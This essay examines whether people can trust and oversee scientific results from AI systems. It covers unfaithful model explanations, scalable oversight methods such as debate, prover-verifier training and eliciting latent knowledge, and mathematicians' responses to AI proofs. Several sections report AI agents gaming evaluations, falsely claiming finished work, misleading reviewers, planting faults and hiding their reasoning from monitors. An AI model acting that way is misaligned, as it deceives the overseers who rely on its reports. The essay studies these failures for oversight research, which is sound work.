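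Mo answers that social pressures give us some reason to trust human explanations. Researchers who give unreliable explanations lose their reputations, institutions can exclude those who commit misconduct, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions. These pressures don't reveal what happens in a researcher's brain, but they discourage careless or dishonest work. AI systems have no reputation to protect, and nobody can punish them in a way that would matter to them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, add that a human expert's understanding belongs to someone the rest of the community can question and challenge. They allow that communities, which have extended membership before, might one day give AI systems the standing to answer for their claims.

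Trust in an AI system as a scientific expert cannot depend on reputation alone. Developers can withdraw an unreliable model or retrain it, which may improve its work more effectively than shame improves a careless scientist's. People can also question an AI system for longer than they could question any colleague. It is harder to tell whether its answers reflect how it reached the result.

People also have similar minds. Goldman explains that Richard Foley based trust in other people partly on this similarity, because someone who trusts her own mind has some reason to trust minds like hers. Long experience has also taught people how human experts tend to go wrong, for example through tiredness, rivalry or attachment to a favourite theory. AI systems can go wrong in ways that nobody expects. Koskinen describes a small, brightly coloured patch, designed by researchers in 2018, that made image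 classifiers label a photograph as a toaster whatever else was in it. No human observer would make this mistake, so experience of human error would not lead anyone to look for it.

Similarity to human minds should not count for too much in judging whether an expert can be trusted. People with similar minds share blind spots. Astronomers, for example, agreed for centuries that the planets moved in circles. An AI system trained on human writing may have absorbed some of the same errors. Similarity mostly helps people guess where an expert will fail, and they can also learn where an AI system fails if they test it long enough.

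### Explanations that AI systems give of their results

An AI system could offer a simplified explanation of a theory that is too difficult for people to understand. This would restore Goldman's first kind of evidence, but the explanation might persuade people without reflecting how the system reached its result.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

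Another Anthropic team measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning included the hint. On average, it did 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a reader could not have used the amount of detail to tell which were honest.

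METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a more encouraging result later that year. When a model could use a hint only by working through several difficult steps, its written reasoning almost always showed those steps. A model can be influenced by a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation. Scientific derivations are more like long calculations, so there is reason to expect their written steps to be informative. However, all these tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and questions with known answers. They also provide little reassurance about a theory that a network never writes out, such as a prediction that comes directly from its parameters.

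An explanation can be useful even if it does not match the system's own process. The addition method taught in school shows that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone can check it, just as physicists could check a short derivation of a new law. Faithfulness to that process matters when people cannot check the result and treat the explanation as a reason to believe it, or when they use the explanation to judge where the theory will fail.

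Suppose the superconductor system explained that a group of alloys superconducts because their atoms vibrate in a certain way. Physicists could use this explanation to predict how the system's answers would change for alloys with heavier atoms, and then run the system to check. If their predictions were usually right, the explanation would describe at least some of what determines the system's answers. If their predictions were no better than before they read the explanation, it would give them no reason to trust the system, however sensible it sounded.

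## Overseeing AI research that people cannot follow

Physicists who doubt a machine's theory can often set it aside until someone has tested it, but people who supervise research done by AI systems have to act sooner. They approve experiments and use the results, and at AI companies they train and release new systems based on findings they may be unable to assess.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains what could go wrong if AI companies automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Several researchers have proposed leaving a growing share of this work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Each generation of agents would help to assess whether the next is safe. If each assessment independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at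 least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 40 per cent. Later experiments expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment research people might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

### Honest errors, pleasing the evaluator and deception

Research by an AI system can mislead people for different reasons, and a check that works against one may fail against another.

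| Source of the flaw | Example | Checks that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An agent draws a general conclusion from a few unusual cases | Repeating the work by another method and testing the conclusion on new cases |
| Optimising for what evaluators reward | An agent resubmits the same model until chance gives it a better score | Hidden tests, and tasks where the right answer is to admit failure |
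| Deliberate deception | An agent plants a fault that appears only after release | Checks that work even against an opponent who knows about them, and evidence of what the system is trying to do |

Even honest errors can be hard to spot when they do not resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name can tell that it is being tested, and a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

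Training an AI agent on human approval can make its errors harder to find, even if the agent has no intent to deceive. Suppose an agent makes a hundred kinds of mistake and reviewers notice ninety of them. Training will tend to remove those ninety and leave the other ten, so reviewers would find nothing wrong with work that still contained mistakes. Companies have also tested models for dishonest shortcuts by giving them impossible coding tasks. According to company reports cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

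AI research needs stricter checks if the system might be deliberately deceptive. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code. A manager may catch most innocent bugs but miss those a programmer has hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to trust the programmer. A deceptive system could also hold back good work, and inspecting the work it submitted would not reveal this. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, but he did not assume the same of later models.

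### When checking is easier than producing

Most plans for oversight depend on people being able to recognise good work they could not have produced. For some problems, they can. An AI system might need an enormous search to colour a map of 1,000 countries with three colours so that neighbours always differ, but anyone can check the result by looking at each border in turn. The check is easy because the system gives a complete answer, the standard is exact, and any mistake shows up at a single border. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantages.

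If the system instead claims that no such colouring exists, it has no colouring to hand over, and mathematicians know of no kind of short, easily checked proof that would work for every such map. Looking for a colouring and failing to find one would reveal little. Claims about safety are often like this. One example is enough to show that an AI system sometimes deceives its users, but to show that it never does, a researcher would have to rule out deception in every situation the system might meet.

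Research can also be hard to check because people disagree about what counts as good work. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as a test score. In empirical science and mathematics, people interpret experiments and check derivations, which they have historically done fairly well. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy or an argument about the dangers of a system nobody has built yet. Neither experiments nor derivations can settle it in time, so people can only think and argue about it, and they often go on disagreeing.

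Einstein's theory of relativity introduced new concepts, but it was not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. An unfamiliar theory may therefore be easier to oversee than a plainly written argument with no measurable consequences.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for people to judge claims that are too complicated to check directly:

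1. A person asks a question, and two AI systems give different answers.
2. The systems take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
3. After a fixed number of statements, the person decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner, which favours systems that expose each other's mistakes.

The judge only has to follow the point that decides the case. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of the board game Go. A judge may be unable to tell from the board who is ahead, but can see who wins once two strong players finish the game.

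Irving and colleagues describe the advantage in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computing they need. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, such as a map colouring. With perfectly played debate, the judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. For example, debate could establish that a map has no valid colouring, because a perfect opponent would produce one if it existed. The result also assumes that the judge is right about the last small point. Real debaters and judges may not meet these conditions.

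In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. The two debaters could see the whole image, and each revealed pixels that supported its own answer. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

Later experiments let debaters read a long story that the judge could not see. In one by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate helped weaker AI judges when they lacked information the debaters had, but gave mixed results when both had the same information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding a text from judges does not weaken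 their ability to reason. A person judging a theory beyond human understanding could have all the information and still be unable to reason about it.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. Cross-examination, for example, made it harder for a debater to use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

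Suppose a debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false, but not which step is wrong. If the opponent has to guess which one, the judge will find the chosen step sound 99 times in 100. The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because correct ones may look the same.

The UK's AI Security Institute explains that a dishonest debater can use a computationally efficient strategy that an honest opponent could defeat only by solving a much harder problem. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this problem. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then marks estimates as too high or too low, and the two continue with smaller claims until the judge can settle one.

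The estimator no longer has to find the faulty step. In the example, it could give every step a 0.99 probability of being correct. If the steps were independent, the probability for the whole argument would be only about 0.37. To raise that figure, the prover would have to show which estimates are wrong, and it might not know where the flaw is either.

A correct argument with 100 steps could have the same problem. Estimating the probability of a certainly true step at 0.99 is only a small error, but 100 such errors reduce the estimate for the conclusion to 0.37. The proof that an honest prover can win without much more computing than its opponent therefore assumes stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. A conclusion supported by several separate experiments might meet this condition, but a derivation in which every step is essential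 probably would not. Formal proof would suit such a derivation better, where it is possible.

### Training systems to write checkable solutions

Debate helps a judge find the weak point in an argument. Developers can also train a system to write arguments that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, learned to write both correct solutions that the verifier would accept and wrong solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the prover's honest solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgements.

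Training the prover only for correct answers improved its accuracy most, but people made more mistakes when they checked its solutions. Training for checkability improved accuracy only about half as much. Developers might avoid this loss of accuracy by training one system to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. This works only if a short checkable argument exists, as it does for school mathematics problems but might not for a new theory of a disease.

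Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. They measured language models' performance in four games, using ratings like those in chess. They then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a final system 400 points above the first, a ten-to-one advantage in chess, oversight succeeded at these rates:

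| Oversight game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about identifying secret killers | 13.5% |
| Finding a fault planted in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

These figures come from curves fitted to results from games, so they do not predict how well oversight would work in laboratories. But they suggest that a chain of overseers can fail even if each is only slightly weaker than the system it oversees, and that the chance of success depends heavily on the task.

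### Asking about the world in human terms

Even a well-argued answer is of little use if a system's words do not mean what people think they mean. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could place a picture of the diamond in front of the camera so that the video looked normal after the diamond was gone. The system might represent the theft internally, because it needs to predict how the thief's actions will affect the video.

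To use that knowledge, developers could train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond in cases where people already know the answer. A reporter could pass this training by translating what the system represents about the diamond, or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answer whenever that person would be right, so the training cannot distinguish between them. When the thief fools the camera, the first method gives the answer that the diamond is gone, and the second that it is safe.

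The first reporter is also harder to build if the system has no concept of a diamond. If the system represents the vault as a collection of atoms, for example, the reporter needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as having the diamond in the vault. People could help write that rule because they know that a diamond is made of carbon atoms, but they would not know where to begin if the system used an alien concept. The correct translation might also be more complicated than a prediction of human beliefs, so training that favours simple solutions could produce the wrong reporter.

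Doctors could face this problem with an AI's theory of disease. They would want to know whether a drug is safe, but the theory might contain nothing that corresponds to "safe" or even to an organ. A reporter that had learned to give the answers doctors expect would be least reliable about harms they do not know to look for.

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, then tried to read the correct answers from the models' internal activity. On a standard measure, their best method recovered 89 per cent of the performance lost to the errors, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to develop the method. This is limited encouragement, because people already had the concepts needed to ask the questions and recognise the correct answers. The experiment therefore did not test whether researchers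 could read an answer expressed in concepts they lacked.

### Automated safety research as a test case

AI companies have begun to use agents for alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures of language models:

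- deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief;
- jailbreaks, where a disguised request gets a model to help with something harmful;
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes;
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how someone has specified a goal;
- power seeking, social bias and privacy violations.

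For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for a training method that would reduce it:

1. An agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
2. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper.
3. The agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five sets of test questions.
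4. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closed half the gap. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the test results, so a method could not easily succeed by improving only some of them. Results of 0.5 on each of three tests gave 0.5 overall, but 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gave 0. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

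In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents' method closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human idea closed 20 per cent.

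The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates a method's quality. The study shows that agents can quickly find methods that improve a known measure, but not that they are better researchers in general.

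The team found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data to imitate a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of these attempts produced a method that the team reported. But the figure counts only detected cheating, and the same model powered the agents and reviewed suspected cases, so the review may share the agents' blind spots. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

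### Research without a fixed score

The researchers in that study chose a number for the agents to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. The agents had six days, a $3,000 budget for using AI models, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

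They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but relied on small or artificial data sets and gave up their more ambitious ideas too early. In one project, several detection methods failed and the agent concluded that no method of that kind could work. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

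The team found no significant reward hacking, so these seem to have been mainly failures of judgement. Hidden tests would not have fixed them, because the agents had to decide which evidence would answer the question. Both reviewers also found the papers hard to read, even after the team had asked the agents for a clearer version. Research can therefore be hard to follow because it is badly written, even when people could understand all the ideas in it.

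The study offers limited evidence that checking research is easier than producing it. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The agents made poor use of the criticism, adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

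The authors could judge the work in depth because they had spent months on the same questions. A theory in a new framework would have no such reviewers. The authors also knew that agents had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, although a second run of one with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Newer models may do better, and the original authors could test them in the same way.

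Carlsmith hopes to automate the more easily tested kind of research first and use it to help automate the other. AI agents could then run many experiments on methods of oversight. For example, they could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training, then see whether physicists outside that field could use the system to reproduce those results. Success would suggest that the oversight method lets people obtain correct results in a field they cannot judge well themselves. It would be weaker evidence that the method works for theories no human expert could judge.

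Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful because someone still has to combine the results into a judgement about safety. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and all would miss the danger if it were false, that chance is at least 10 per cent. The overall conclusion could therefore be far too confident even if every study is competent and clearly written.

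### Whether people should have to understand a result before using it

A strict rule would forbid acting on AI research until a person understood why it was correct. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses a similar hope for AI debate, that people would rely only on answers whose reasoning a human had fully understood. Understanding would let supervisors look for errors that no existing test covers. *The Industrialization of Research* argues that without this understanding, people may be unable to tell when a theory breaks down, and may come to need AI systems to explain theories as well as produce them, which would make supervisors dependent on the systems they oversee.

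But applying the rule to everything would do a good deal of harm. It would stop mathematicians from using a theorem that several independent proof checkers had accepted, and forecasters from issuing storm warnings based on a well-tested opaque model. It could also reduce accuracy, as Kirchner's team found with school mathematics. People can feel that they understand something false, so a rule based on their sense of understanding might favour systems that write persuasive explanations. And if only one AI company followed the rule, it might fall behind its competitors and face pressure to drop it.

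People can reasonably demand less understanding when they can measure the result, limit the damage and reverse the decision. For example, a chemist choosing which alloy to make next can rely on a theory with a good test record. The case for requiring understanding is strongest when a company wants to release a powerful AI system and the evidence of its safety rests on an argument rather than on tested outcomes. A serious mistake might be irreversible, and successful tests on a weaker system might not apply to the new one. At a minimum, the people who approve the release should understand what the evidence is meant to show, which assumptions its parts share and what would happen if those assumptions were false.

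They may be unable to understand even this much, and more AI-written explanations may not help. They would then have to approve the release without adequate grounds or delay it until they had better ones. For this reason, Carlsmith considers the ability to hold back AI development extremely important. He argues that even if agents can do much of the safety research, people will still need time to do it and to evaluate the results.

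## Whether science still needs human understanding

People who supervise AI research want to understand it so that they can catch its mistakes. This reason would matter much less if AI systems rarely made any. In their October 2026 paper, Heidari and Mohseni start by imagining, as Krenn and Champion do, an oracle whose answers are always right but come without explanation. They think people should use the answers, but they give three reasons why something would still be missing if nobody understood them: understanding is valuable in itself, people need it to notice and correct failures, and a society that doesn't understand the science it relies on cannot question that science or decide together what direction it should take.

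Mathematicians had to face these arguments early, because in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that had defeated people for decades.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog, and the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

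The medallists argue that famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because solving one was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the new ideas, until ideally a student could learn them from a textbook. On this view, solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and a company that uses famous problems to show off its AI models can solve more of them without adding to that understanding. The medallists also fear that ideas from AI systems will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them and pass them on. They do not ask for a ban, and they say AI could speed up genuine mathematical study.

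In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but not that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he does not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

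Gowers accepts the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that repeated differences of other powers also become constant, and when he was later taught about difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers did not know that. People can therefore still learn from working on a problem after its solution is published, although the publication may stop them from trying.

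Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects the declaration more firmly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians already use theorems they do not fully understand, so he considers formally verified machine proofs an addition to their tools. He adds that finding longitude at sea was once a celebrated problem, and that nobody regrets using GPS to do it now.

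These examples support Nguyen's argument less than they seem to. Specialists in finite simple groups understood the classification between them, and some have spent decades writing a simpler version, partly because they feared that the understanding would die out with their generation. Relativity makes the clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day, which would add about 11 kilometres of position error each day if left uncorrected. Sailors don't need to know this, but the engineers did. Heidari and Mohseni draw the same distinction. In the past, when people stopped doing a task, the understanding it required usually passed to specialists or toolmakers, whereas an AI system can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples would have been a better example for Nguyen because it explains so little, although people designed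 its method.

In the other response in the same post, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding. But he observes that universities and journals have rewarded published results for decades, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematics videos, suggests changing the reward by giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" academic credit similar to what a new proof has earned. This would be harder to administer, because Lean can check a proof but no program can establish that an explanation helps people understand.

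### Understanding as an end in itself

The reactions to the Riemann proof in November show how mathematicians separate a result from an understanding of it. James Maynard of Oxford, who had signed the declaration, called the proof a historic milestone, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof while others were still checking the code. In the same report, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad was not a neutral observer, because he had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who wrote the rival draft, but he was objecting to how Alpöge released the proof, not to its correctness.

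Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. But she also said that mathematicians need to know why a result holds, and that their work has always been to build structures and understand them.

If understanding is valuable in itself, people have a reason to go on doing mathematics after machines overtake them, just as they still play chess. It is harder to see why others should pay for it. In a Boston Review essay, a mathematician suggests that his colleagues use the word "understanding" partly because it sounds more respectable than saying they earn their living by playing. He found a form of the word "understand" in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from his department that year, though this may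 show only what mathematicians expect funders to approve of. But people can enjoy an activity that is also worthwhile, and governments pay for astronomy partly because many people who will never use a telescope want to know what the universe is like. An oracle that could state the age of the universe, but not explain how anyone could tell, would give them less of what they want.

The argument supports keeping some human science, but it gives no strong reason to delay a discovery that would help people. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and a patient waiting for a treatment would probably value the treatment more than an explanation of how it works.

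### Chiang's interpreters

In a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000, the American writer Ted Chiang considered what human scientists might do if research moved beyond their understanding. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. Gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", whose enhanced minds have taken them far ahead of ordinary scientists. They share their findings through a direct digital link between brains, and the editors have received no original research for 25 years. Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest interpret the metahumans' work by studying translations of their papers, taking their devices apart to learn the principles behind them, and observing their laboratories from a distance.

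The editorial answers critics who think interpreting metahuman research is a waste of time, like investigating how to smelt bronze when someone else already sells steel. It replies that humans are not competing with metahumans, that interpretation adds to human knowledge, and that human scientists may find uses that metahumans overlooked because metahumans are unaware of human concerns.

The mathematicians writing expositions of the Riemann proof are already doing this kind of work. If they succeed, they will understand the theorem as well as if a person had discovered it. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn argues that nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it, so readers have to question an idea and reconstruct it for themselves. Interpreters who did this would be doing much of what scientists have always done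 with one another's discoveries.

However, Chiang's interpreters depend on someone else to choose the problems, and they can only work on what they can translate. The story also makes the metahumans harmless. Readers never learn what ordinary people could do if they thought a metahuman theory was wrong or objected to how the metahumans used it.

### Extending theories and noticing failure

Cohn thinks understanding and usefulness are inseparable because people who lack understanding don't know what to ask. Someone outside mathematics often asks a mathematical question that isn't the one they most need answered. Tao says in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) that engineers and physicists don't search the latest journals for theorems, so a result has to reach textbooks before they can use it, and it won't get there unless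 somebody explains it.

In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician in Tennessee gives the example of compressed sensing, a method that has made MRI scans much shorter. Patients used to have to lie still in the scanner for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than anyone had thought necessary. They had to understand several areas of mathematics and ask the right question, which he believes current AI models would not have known how to do.

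That is a guess about current models, and the argument gets weaker as they improve. The work that followed the Riemann proof suggests that AI systems can already extend proofs. June Huh of Princeton, another signatory, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability* that solving a major problem matters because it lets people ask the next question. He distinguishes a new result from a new direction of thought, and asks whether an AI system trained only on mathematics from before 1900 could match what people achieved in the following century. If it could, mathematics would no longer need people to extend it, though people might still want to do so.

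Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how the prime factors of two numbers are related to those of their sum. Other mathematicians could not fully understand the proof, and Cohn says that even if it is valid, it has had less impact than one would hope. But part of the difficulty is that they don't know whether the theorem is proved. If Mochizuki had supplied a Lean proof, they could have used the theorem at once and would have lacked only his method.

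A result can sometimes help researchers before anyone understands or confirms it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems, had made his work easier by removing technical difficulties. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru reports that it still awaited checking, so Kim may face those difficulties again if it is wrong.

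A better reason for keeping people who understand a subject is that they may notice when an AI system fails. Even a system that has always been right may go wrong in a new field, and Heidari and Mohseni argue that confirming its reliability takes a check that does not rest entirely on the system itself. In one of the experiments they cite, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how well experts provide such a check. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. People who understand a subject may therefore fail to notice a machine's mistakes if they see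 its answer first, which is why Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to interpret their results before they consult an AI system.

### Illusions of understanding

People can also lose understanding without realising it. In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead science to "produce more but understand less". They described several illusions. Scientists might think they understand a phenomenon deeply because a model predicts it well. They might believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis, rather than only those that suit AI tools. And they might treat a model as neutral although it reflects its builders' choices.

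Messeri and Crockett drew on earlier psychology, including a 2016 study by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which people read about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows. Participants rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though the text did not include the explanation. If people regard AI systems as experts, a machine's theory could have the same effect.

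Later studies support parts of the warning:

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, 2025 | Nearly 1,000 Turkish school students practising mathematics with or without a chatbot | Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with it, but later exam scores without it were 17 per cent lower |
| Shen and Tamkin, 2026 | 52 programmers learning a new software library with or without AI help | Those with help scored 50 per cent on a test of understanding, the others 67 per cent |
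| Hao and colleagues, 2026 | 41.3 million research papers, with and without AI methods | Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but AI research covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent narrower |

The school experiment comes closest to showing an illusion, because the students who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely removed the harm, so the effect depends on how people use AI. The study of papers is consistent with the concern that AI narrows exploration, but it does not show how broad scientists thought their own work was, and those who adopted AI may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. None of these studies looked at experienced scientists working with a theory they could not follow. To test this directly, researchers could ask such scientists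 how well they understood the theory and then have them predict its results in new cases without running the model.

### Whether insisting on understanding slows discovery

People could spend more time on discovery if they spent less on understanding. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, a July 2026 paper, raises this objection as a caveat and gives some grounds for taking it seriously. AI agents that cooperate on a task can drift from human language towards codes of their own, and some language models have begun to reason in internal numbers instead of written words. Requiring such systems to put each step into human terms could hold them back.

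The paper argues that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can refute. It cites the philosopher Mario Bunge, who held that a theory which only relates inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" for anyone to question. When such an opaque model fails, its developers can only retrain it. The paper also reports that AI models with physical laws built into them need less data and cope better with new cases. Looking for simple laws may therefore speed up discovery. But a law that is simple for a machine could still use concepts that people lack.

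It also concedes that some subjects may have no simple theory. Physicists can calculate a planet's orbit without considering its atoms because the two differ so much in scale. But in much of chemistry and biology, processes at different scales affect one another. Accurate prediction without a clear explanation may be the best anyone can do there, and insisting on an explanation would waste time.

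Understanding can also come after discovery. The paper mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomials, that Anthropic's model Fable found. The construction was opaque at first, but later work explained it in geometric terms and generalised it, without anyone having to delay the discovery.

Heidari and Mohseni use this order to answer the objection that delays in human-led science cause deaths. If a new drug would save 2,000 people a year, waiting five years to find out how it works would lead to 10,000 deaths. They would let doctors use the drug as soon as trials showed that it worked, but label it "verified" and not "understood". Any later argument that relied on it would have to mention that label. Researchers would first try to explain the findings that would do the most harm if they proved wrong, or that the most other work depends on.

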